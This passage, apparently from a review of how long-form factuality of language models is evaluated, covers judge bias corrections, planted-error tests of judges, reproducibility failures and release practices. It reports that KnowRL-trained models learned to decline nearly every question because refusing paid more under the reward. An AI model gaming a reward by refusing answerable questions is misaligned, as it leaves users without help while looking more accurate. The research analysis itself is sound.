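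The practical gains have been modest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that using leading models of the time as judges multiplied the value of human labels by less than 2, except when the model being judged was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of verdicts increased the gains and brought one more case slightly above 2. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the multiplier stayed below 2 for every model that GPT-4 judged. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

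In an audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections were correct. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, where VeriScore accepted 35% of claims, its verdicts would have a correlation of roughly 0.60 with the human ones. Combined with VeriScore's verdicts, each human label would then be as informative as at most about 1.55 human labels alone. The true figure is probably lower, because the audit's rates exclude claims on which annotators disagreed.

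More recent methods rely on stronger assumptions about the judge or on careful choice of queries. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. Such assumptions can reduce the number of labels needed, but they reintroduce bias if they are wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) focuses on finding the best few items in a ranking instead of measuring every item's score. With a Llama judge and a budget of 120 queries, correcting the judge's bias raised recall of the top items from 0.50 to 0.61, and also choosing the queries well raised it to 0.82. Choosing them well without correcting the bias had almost no effect (0.51). These results don't contradict the limit, because they concern a different task and don't measure how many human labels the method saves.

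A judge's bias can differ between models, so researchers have to estimate it again for every model they evaluate. Comparing ten models with 200 labelled answers each would cost about $8,000 at the FActScore price.

### When the labelled answers differ from the rest

All these corrections assume that the labelled answers resemble the unlabelled ones in some respect. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that both are random samples from the same source. The correction from error rates assumes less, because the share of supported claims can differ between the two sets as long as a and b stay the same.

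Suppose researchers use human labels of an old model's claims to correct a judge's scores for a new model. The old model has a precision of 50%, and the new one has a precision of 90%. The judge accepted 90% of the old model's true claims and 30% of its false ones, so it estimated the old model's precision at 60%, which was 10 points too high.

| How the judge treats the new model | Judge's score | Corrected with the average difference | Corrected with the error rates |
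|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as before | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Accepts 60% of false claims | 87% | 77% | 95% |
| Accepts 80% of true claims | 75% | 65% | 75% |

The true precision is 90% in every row. Subtracting the old 10-point difference makes the score less accurate each time, because the judge overrated the old model but underrates the new one. The correction from error rates recovers the true precision in the first row but not in the other two. In simulations, Lee and colleagues likewise found that this correction stayed unbiased when only the share of correct answers changed, while prediction-powered inference did not.

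The human labels from 2023 are therefore a poor basis for correcting scores of current models. Even the more robust correction assumes that the judge detects a 2026 model's errors at the same rate as InstructGPT's, and checking that requires human labels for some of the new model's answers. The safest design is to have people label a random sample of the new model's answers to the same prompts, using the same evidence source.

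The sample need not be uniform if the researchers know each item's chance of selection. Huang and colleagues chose sentences that were important or likely to be wrong, which makes good use of expert time. But an average over such a sample overstates the error rate unless the researchers weight each sentence to correct for its chance of selection.

None of the corrections can fix errors in the human labels, because they move the judge's score towards the score these annotators would have given, including any mistakes. If annotators overlook evidence for 5% of true claims, the corrected precision of a model that is right 90% of the time will be about 4.5 percentage points too low, even with a perfect judge.

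### Planting errors in correct answers

Researchers can avoid paying for labels on natural errors by changing some of the facts in a correct answer, so that they already know which claims are false. Huang and colleagues used this technique to test human experts, and it can also test automated judges.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers typically drawn from Wikipedia. They processed each answer in six steps to create several versions with increasing amounts of error.

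1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer, which produces version A0.
2. A parser finds phrases that are likely to carry facts, such as dates, quantities and objects of verbs. It leaves out the grammatical subject.
3. The program drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top part of the list, for example 80%.
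5. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
6. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but false details, which produces versions A1 to A4. Each version keeps the errors of the one before.

In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date the Declaration was adopted from July 4 to August 5. A2 also changes the year from 1776 to 1781, A3 calls the federal holiday an "unofficial event", and A4 says the colonies broke away from Spain. The 100 questions produced 500 texts.

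To check the machine's errors, a human expert wrote alternative versions for 20 of the questions. Two evaluators compared the machine's version with the expert's at each level without knowing which was which. Excluding A0, 82.5% of the 80 pairs were ties. The machine's versions did slightly better overall, and Gharsallah and colleagues concluded that they were no worse than the expert's.

The two evaluators gave the same verdict on only 41 of the 80 pairs, and kappa was 0.11. Low agreement is unsurprising if the versions are hard to tell apart, and the evaluators preferred opposite versions in only two cases. But they judged only whether a version suited its intended level of error. They did not check that each changed detail was false, or compare the errors with those models make naturally. Gharsallah and colleagues found some flawed examples, including changes that left the main point of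 an answer intact and others that made the answer contradict itself.

### Which judges noticed the damage

Gharsallah and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. One reads the whole answer and scores it from 1 to 5. The other splits the answer into claims, compares them with the correct answer and calculates an F1 score. For the second kind, they used RAGAS, an existing tool, and a cheaper version in which an open model splits the text and a small classifier decides whether the claims agree.

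The table gives the correlation between the level of error and the judge's score for six of the nine combinations tested. A perfect judge would have a correlation of −1, because its scores should fall as the errors increase. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the fall follows a straight line, while Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores.

| Judge | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
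|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Overall score | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Overall score | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim by claim (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim, with classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim by claim, with classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

All three claim-based judges tracked the damage better than any of the six judges that gave an overall score. The clearest comparison is Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both groups and did better when it only had to split the text. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since a judge limited to five whole numbers cannot register small changes. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and newer models may be better at giving overall scores.

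Correlations also can't show whether the scores are at the right level. Both correlations could be a perfect −1 even for a judge that shrinks the differences between the versions.

Every judge in the study was also given the correct answer, so the test measured how well judges compare two texts and did not require them to find evidence. In practice, a judge of long-form answers usually has no correct answer to consult, and most of the mistakes that Min and colleagues traced in their judge came from the evidence it retrieved.

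### Why natural errors can be harder to catch

A planted error usually replaces one specific detail with another, so it directly contradicts the correct text, but many natural errors don't. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues inspected, only ten conflicted with a single Wikipedia sentence over a word, name, number or date. Another three contradicted a sentence less obviously, seven required reading a whole page, and five were subjective. A judge could catch every changed date in a planted test and still miss most of these 30 claims.

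The way Gharsallah and colleagues plant errors also excludes some common mistakes. Their program never changes a sentence's subject or a phrase taken from the question, so it cannot produce a biography of the wrong person. By A4 it has changed most of the important facts, whereas a current model may make only a few errors in a long answer. The planted errors are also local substitutions, while a model that makes one mistake may then write several sentences consistent with it.

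Gharsallah and colleagues cite BUMP, a 2023 dataset of summaries with planted errors, whose creators wrote all 889 errors by hand because they found that model-written errors differed systematically from human ones. A language model asked to write a false detail may likewise choose different details from one trying to answer correctly. If the judge belongs to the same model family, it may also be unusually good or bad at recognising those substitutions.

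Tests with planted errors are even less useful for estimating how often a judge rejects true claims. The unaltered text in these tests comes from well-documented answers, and the judge is given the reference. A model's true claims about an obscure person may be much harder to confirm.

Using planted errors to estimate b can therefore produce a badly wrong correction. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims, 10% of planted errors and 40% of natural ones, and its verdicts give a model a precision of 60%. The corrected precision is 62.5% using the rate from planted errors, but 40% using the rate from natural errors.

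A judge that misses planted errors has failed to notice real errors. FBI, a 2024 study that Gharsallah and colleagues describe, planted errors in answers across 22 categories and found that language-model judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. A team can therefore use planted errors to rule out weak judges cheaply before paying for human labels.

To show that a judge also catches natural errors, researchers need people to identify a sample of them. With 30 such errors, an observed catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, small enough to distinguish it from a 90% catch rate on planted errors. If 95% of a model's claims are supported, people would have to label about 600 claims to find 30 errors, and more if the errors are concentrated in a few answers.

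## What to fix, record and release so that others can check a result

A small labelled set can support a careful estimate, but outsiders can check that estimate only if they know how the researchers reached it. For example, they need to know which version of the judge the researchers used and which web pages it retrieved.

A repeat of a study may reproduce a value (a single number), a finding (a relationship between numbers) or a conclusion (the broader claim that researchers draw from them). *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes this distinction from earlier work. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, one of the five methods they tested, it scored 54.2 on biographies, compared with 47.9 in the original paper, so they did not reproduce the value. They reproduced the finding that FLAME beats standard training, but not the conclusion that it does so without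 making answers less helpful.

Reproducing a score doesn't show that the score measures truth. If the encyclopedia has the wrong year for Orla Venning's catalogue, every team that follows the same procedure will label the wrong year as supported. Similarly, KnowRL's gain in accuracy reproduced even though the model gave fewer correct answers after training.

### What five published methods left out

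Amatya and colleagues compared what the developers of each method had released with what their papers describe.

| Method | What was missing or different | What happened in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | No code, trained models or reward models, and OpenAI had retired the judge | Substitutes may explain the lower helpfulness, but nobody can tell |
| FactAlign | Unclear which general-purpose data the training included | Training without such data made the model worse |
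| KnowRL | The learning rate in the code was ten times the one in the paper | Models trained at the released rate refused almost every question |
| FactGRPO | Only 3,706 of about 4,000 training prompts were recoverable, and the released settings gave no weight to the reward's separate term for detail | The repeat used the recovered prompts |
| FAITH | The last stage had no training data and no settings for Llama 3 | The repeat left that stage out |

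KnowRL shows how much training settings can matter. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model that is right with probability p averages 3p − 1 points per attempt, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In runs at the released learning rate, the model declined 98 to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training. With the paper's learning rate and its preliminary training stage, the figure was about 0.2%.

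A formatting error in the released code also hid part of the model's reasoning from the step that scores facts, reducing the number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. Fixing the error did not stop the refusals.

The KnowRL model that the developers released also declined most questions. The developers may have trained it with settings closer to those in the code than to those in the paper, but Amatya and colleagues could not inspect the training.

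Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about such discrepancies, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of publication. They supplied the missing data for the last stage but confirmed that they had lost the Llama 3 settings. A complete release is therefore more reliable than asking developers for missing material later.

Early readers also cannot check a result if its material is only promised for later. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025), a preprint that introduces a measure of factual recall, lists the right things to release: code, datasets, generated texts, prompts and annotator instructions. But the repository was to become public only after a venue had accepted and published the paper.

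Researchers seldom list such gaps among the limitations of their work. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations reported in language-technology papers, found a reproducibility gap listed in only 181 papers (1.13%). One example is a warning that results from GPT-4 may be hard to reproduce if the service changes. The figure is probably low because researchers rarely notice or mention the problem; outsiders who try to repeat studies run into it far more often.

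### A record for every claim

Two teams may report different averages because they extracted different claims, found different evidence or judged the same evidence differently. The published averages don't show which of these happened, but a record for each claim lets others find out. The record for the claim that Orla Venning kept bees could look like this:

| Item to release | Entry for this claim | What others can do with it |
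|---|---|---|
| Prompt and full answer | The request, the biography, the model's version and settings, and the date | Check that the claim reflects what the model wrote |
| Extracted claim | "She kept bees in later life", from the second sentence | Run another judge on the same claims, or redo the extraction |
| Evidence as retrieved | Five passages from the encyclopedia entry as it stood on 1 June 2026 | Tell a failed search from a misread passage |
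| Each annotator's label | A: not supported. B: irrelevant. Final: not supported | Recalculate agreement, or settle disputes by another rule |
| Guidelines | Version 3, with the rule on irrelevant claims | Label new answers in the same way |
| Judge's verdict | Not supported, with the judge's version and instructions | Recalculate the judge's accuracy if the label changes |

Others need the text of the evidence, because a linked page may change, and each annotator's labels, because a final label hides disagreement. Guidelines should include examples of hard cases, since a rule such as "mark irrelevant claims" leaves much to the annotator's judgment. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, for instance, a claim about a related person counts as irrelevant in a biography, and annotators who are unsure have to choose "irrelevant". Another team with the opposite default would get a different precision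 from the same answers.

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* cites a text mining study that traced 80% of failed reproduction attempts to missing information about the datasets.

### Settings that change the score

Evaluators should name the exact version of the judge, because a company can change the model behind a general name. A dated version solves this only until the company retires it, as happened to FLAME's judge. A judge with open weights, which anyone can download and run, lasts longer, but somebody still has to keep a copy. Lage and Ostermann found that the original LLaMA weights used by one version of FActScore's judge were no longer easy to obtain. Newer LLaMA versions can't replace them because they are different models.

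K also needs a fixed value. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for the same biographies, setting K to the median number of claims from each of five groups of models in turn.

| Group that determined K | K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, five of them versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
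| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One model alone | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score varies by 0.11 although its answers never change. The five FAITH versions wrote answers of only a few words, which lowered the median to 5 and raised every model's measured recall. The order of the three models stays the same in every row, so the main danger is comparing scores from different papers. A study can avoid this by choosing K before the test and publishing S and T for each answer, so readers can calculate F1 at any K.

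Average precision also depends on a less visible choice, how to score answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero, and FAITH's average on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1%. Leaving them out raises it to 78.1%. Both figures are hard to interpret without the number of claims, which was 0.1 per answer, so a report should give claim counts and refusal rates beside precision.

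The report should also state how the judge treats irrelevant and repeated claims. VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers. In biographies of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles as claims and accepted them.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. When VeriScore ran twice on the same answers, it extracted identical claim lists from fewer than half of them. Amatya and colleagues had a different judge, SAFE, score one model twice on 64 prompts, and the F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. The 95% interval for that difference, −2.1 to 5.0 points, included the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign's released model. They then scored FactAlign and its starting model together on 190 prompts, in the same judge session and with the same search system. This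 paired comparison again showed a gain of 2.7 points, but its interval of 1.3 to 4.2 excluded zero, which made the result convincing.

Evaluators can also repeat the training, which takes more compute but measures a different source of random variation. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO twice because their first run left out the relevance part of the reward. They published both sets of results, and the long-form scores differed by less than two points.

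Reporting results on every dataset tested also helps readers judge whether an improvement was due to chance. If a method has no effect and its developers test it on ten independent datasets, the chance of a statistically significant improvement on at least one of them is about 22%, given a 2.5% chance on each. Readers can't detect this problem if the paper shows only the successful dataset. It also helps to write down the datasets and the expected result in advance, as Amatya and colleagues did when they predicted that their short FactGRPO run would gain far less than the published one.

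### A blind audit held back until the end

If researchers choose a judge because it agrees best with a set of human labels, its agreement with those labels will overstate how well it agrees with other human labels. They therefore need to test it on labels that they did not use to choose the judge, its instructions or its thresholds. The annotators should not see the judge's verdicts or know which model wrote the answer, because either could influence their labels.

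The audit of VeriScore shows why researchers should record how they drew their sample. Amatya and colleagues took at most one claim from each answer, so the claims were close to independent. They also drew equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, which helps to find both kinds of mistake but makes the sample unrepresentative. They warn that agreement on the sample is not the same as agreement on all claims. VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of the sampled claims. In the untrained model's biographies, it accepted an average of 12.0 claims out of 27.6. If, as in the sample, 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections are right, overall agreement on the biographies would be about 79%. Readers can make this adjustment only if they know how the researchers drew the sample.

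The professionals who labelled Niwa and colleagues' Japanese answers took three minutes a claim. At that pace, two annotators would need a combined 30 hours to each label the same 300 claims. Most research teams that can pay to train a model can afford this.

### Would other annotators reach the same result?

All of this helps others to repeat the automated part of a study, but new annotators may label the same texts differently. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, argue that if the reliability of human evaluations is unknown, so is the reliability of automated measures validated against them.

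The ReproHum project set out to have several laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology. Its researchers searched two leading venues for papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116 that looked suitable. Fewer than 5% could be repeated from public information alone. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers and the type of participant in 37.

The team then wrote to the authors and got replies for 39% of the papers. Many who replied could no longer help, most often because they had left their position, usually a graduate student one, and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with enough information for 15 papers (13%). It chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unsafe. Reiter, who works on the project, calls the findings "pretty depressing" in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*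 (2024).

The project had already excluded experiments that would cost more than about $2,000 in evaluator payments or that needed highly specialised participants such as doctors. Repeating the labelling of Niwa and colleagues' dataset ($14,632) or DeepFact-Bench (at least $12,000) would exceed that spending limit. The factuality labels that are most demanding to produce are therefore the least likely to be checked independently.

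Belz and her colleagues gave up on exact copies. They now correct and standardise an experiment first, then have two laboratories run it. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, list 26 experiments repeated since 2023. They measure closeness with a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, for which *RecourseBench* (2026) gives the formula:

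CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores and s* is an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation. Belz and colleagues multiply the result by 100 and call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean.

One of the experiments concerns factual accuracy. Two evaluators with internet access had judged whether definitions of scientific terms written by three systems contained errors. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with two new evaluators, who gave 300 ratings each. The table shows the share of definitions with errors.

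| System | Original, both evaluators found an error | Repeat, both | Original, at least one | Repeat, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In the original study, SVM was clearly the most accurate system and DExperts the least. In the repeat, SVM came last by the stricter count, and all three systems tied by the looser one. The average CV* was 59 for the stricter count and 39 for the looser one.

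The evaluators within each pair agreed fairly often, yet a reader would have drawn a different conclusion from each pair. The difference between the two counts is the share of definitions on which exactly one evaluator found an error, so the original pair agreed on 78 to 81% of each system's definitions and the new pair on 73 to 79%. A kappa from two annotators therefore can't show that two others would produce the same ranking.

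Belz and colleagues also gave the task to language models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluation. The researchers take this as a sign that the original ranking was closer to the truth. They may be right, but the models and the first evaluators could share a bias, and agreement with a model is weak support for labels meant to test models.

In another experiment, evaluators counted the facts in a text that its input supported or contradicted. The supported counts were fairly repeatable, with a CV* of 12, while the contradicted counts had a CV* of 85. This may be partly because contradictions are rarer, and the same absolute difference is larger relative to a smaller mean. Suppose two teams label a very accurate model's output and find precisions of 95% and 97%. The CV* for precision is 2, which counts as good, but the CV* for the corresponding error rates, 5%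 and 3%, is 50, which counts as poor. Claims that a model makes a certain percentage fewer errors depend on the error rate, which is the less repeatable of the two measures.

Some other repeats agreed better with the original studies. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) had people rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how much they covered, for 40 inputs, and the results supported the original study's main conclusions. Of the six experiments repeated for 2025, three kept every pairwise ranking of systems. In a fourth, one laboratory confirmed the ranking and another reversed it. The fifth was the factual-accuracy experiment. The sixth tested style transfer. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) copied that experiment's conditions closely but got significantly different results, with the system that had originally come first coming last.

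Experiments with more evaluators tended to have more repeatable results. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a CV* below 23. But evaluators in these experiments often answered simple questions with few possible answers, so the number of evaluators may not be the cause. Factuality labelling is demanding and usually has one to three people per claim, so it is among the kinds of experiment whose results were least repeatable.

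Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can give different results either because they sample different items or evaluators, or because of poor practice. A single repeat isn't enough to distinguish these causes. A developer of a labelled dataset could at least have a second team label a few hundred claims using only the written guidelines, and report whether the ranking of models stays the same. Researchers can use the project's standard form, HEDS, to record who the evaluators were, what they saw and what instructions they had.

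### Correcting labels without losing old scores

Labelled datasets contain mistakes, and correcting them makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Experts can revise the labels in DeepFact-Bench after an audit, so Huang and colleagues keep a snapshot of each version and a log of the changes. They also tie every reported result to one version and periodically test the revision process on hidden claims with known answers.

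Version numbers help researchers avoid comparing scores from different versions of a dataset. To compare old judges with new ones, researchers also need the old judges' verdicts, which they can rescore against the corrected labels. Suppose a dataset has 100 claims with two possible labels, and version 1.1 corrects the labels of six claims. An old judge's accuracy could rise or fall by up to six percentage points, and researchers can't calculate the change without its verdicts on those six claims.

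| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with version 1.0 | 84 | 82 |
| Matches on the six labels before correction | 5 | 1 |
| Matches on the six labels after correction | 1 | 5 |
| Matches with version 1.1 | 80 | 86 |

The ranking reverses although neither judge has changed. If both sets of verdicts are public, anyone can recalculate the scores in minutes, even if a company has since retired one of the judges. If judge A's verdicts are private, a reader knows only that its new score is between 78 and 90.

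The log should record who proposed each change and on what evidence, so that others can rescore a verifier after excluding any labels it helped to revise. Small corrections are best released together, perhaps once a year, because a dataset that changes every week gives researchers no fixed version to test against. A study can report its result on both the version it started with and the latest one.

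### Costs and objections

Releasing answers can harm the people they describe. Amatya and colleagues published model-generated biographies with a warning that the texts contain false claims about real people and are not a source of biographical information. A warning may not stop a search engine or another model from picking up the claims. Researchers can limit the risk by releasing such texts only to people who agree to conditions, or by choosing subjects who died long ago. Conversations with users are harder to release safely, because removing names may not hide who wrote them. Annotators also deserve protection, and researchers can replace their names with codes and still calculate agreement.

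Stored web pages raise a copyright problem because someone else usually owns them. A dataset can include each page's address, the date and the short passage that decided the label, with the full page kept in a restricted archive. This gives readers most of what they need to check a claim that a passage supports. It works less well for a claim with no support, because readers would need to see everything the search returned to confirm that none of it supported the claim. Openly licensed sources such as Wikipedia avoid much of the copyright problem but offer a narrower range of evidence.

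Public labels can also end up in training data, and a judge that has learned them will score well on them without being better at checking facts. Keeping some labels private guards against this, and a judge that does much better on the public labels than on the private ones may have been trained on the public ones. But outsiders can't inspect private labels for mistakes, so an independent body could hold them, run judges on request and let a few reviewers examine them.

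Open judges may be weaker than commercial ones, as some were in Lage and Ostermann's tests. When Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers to TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactAlign scored highest with GPT-4o as judge and FLAME scored highest with the open judge, both by tiny margins. The open judge also left up to 58 of the 817 answers ungraded. Nobody compared either judge with people on these answers, so the differences don't show which judge was more accurate. A study can use the stronger judge for its main result, publish all of that judge's verdicts, and add scores from an open judge that others can rerun.

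Complete records take time, so a small team may reasonably prioritise the answers, claims and labels. Nobody can recreate these later, but someone else can often rewrite missing code.

### What each practice can and cannot do

| Practice | Failure it prevents | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Release the code, trained models and exact settings | Outsiders train a different model from the one in the paper | A gain that exists only on one dataset |
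| Release answers, claims and retrieved evidence | Nobody can find out why two scores differ | Evidence that is wrong or incomplete |
| Release guidelines and each annotator's label | A final label conceals disagreement | Mistakes that all the annotators share |
| Name the judge's version, or use open weights | Scores shift when a company changes the judge | Errors that the judge makes every time |
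| Fix K and the rule for empty answers in advance | The same answers get different scores | A K that doesn't suit the question |
| Repeat runs and score models together | Chance variation looks like an improvement | A bias that is the same in every run |
| Report claim counts, refusals and relevance | A model gains by declining or padding | Important facts that the answers omit |
| Hold back a blind human audit | Researchers test a judge on the labels they used to choose it | Rare errors that a small sample misses |
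| Report every dataset tried | A lucky result looks general | Kinds of question that nobody tested |
| Repeat the labelling with new annotators | The habits of one pair decide the ranking | Evidence that misleads both groups |
| Number the versions and log the changes | Scores against different labels look comparable | Old scores without published verdicts |

*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard framework for reporting evaluations. A study with a single labelled dataset can report the essentials in one paragraph. The models and figures in this example are invented.

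> We compared models A and B on 200 English prompts that ask for short biographies. A declined ten prompts and B declined four, and we scored the 188 that both answered. A's answers averaged 31 claims and B's averaged 36. We counted irrelevant claims (4% for A, 9% for B) as unsupported. An open model, version 2.1, judged the claims against a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 June 2026, and we averaged three runs. Precision was 84% for A and 79% for B, a difference of 5 points (95% interval 2 to 8, calculated over prompts). F1@30 was 0.82 for A and 0.83 for B, and we chose K = 30 before the test. Two annotators, who saw neither the judge's verdicts nor the models' names, labelled 300 random claims from each model, with at most two from any answer. They agreed on 88% of claims (kappa 0.53) and settled the rest by discussion. By their labels, precision was 87% for A and 83% for B, a difference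 of 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10), so the human labels alone do not establish which model is more precise. On LongFact, where we have no human labels, A scored 1 point lower than B. Version 1.0 of our data contains all answers, claims, retrieved passages, guidelines, verdicts and individual labels. The results measure how often Wikipedia supports claims in English biographies. They do not show that unsupported claims are false, or that A is more accurate on other subjects.
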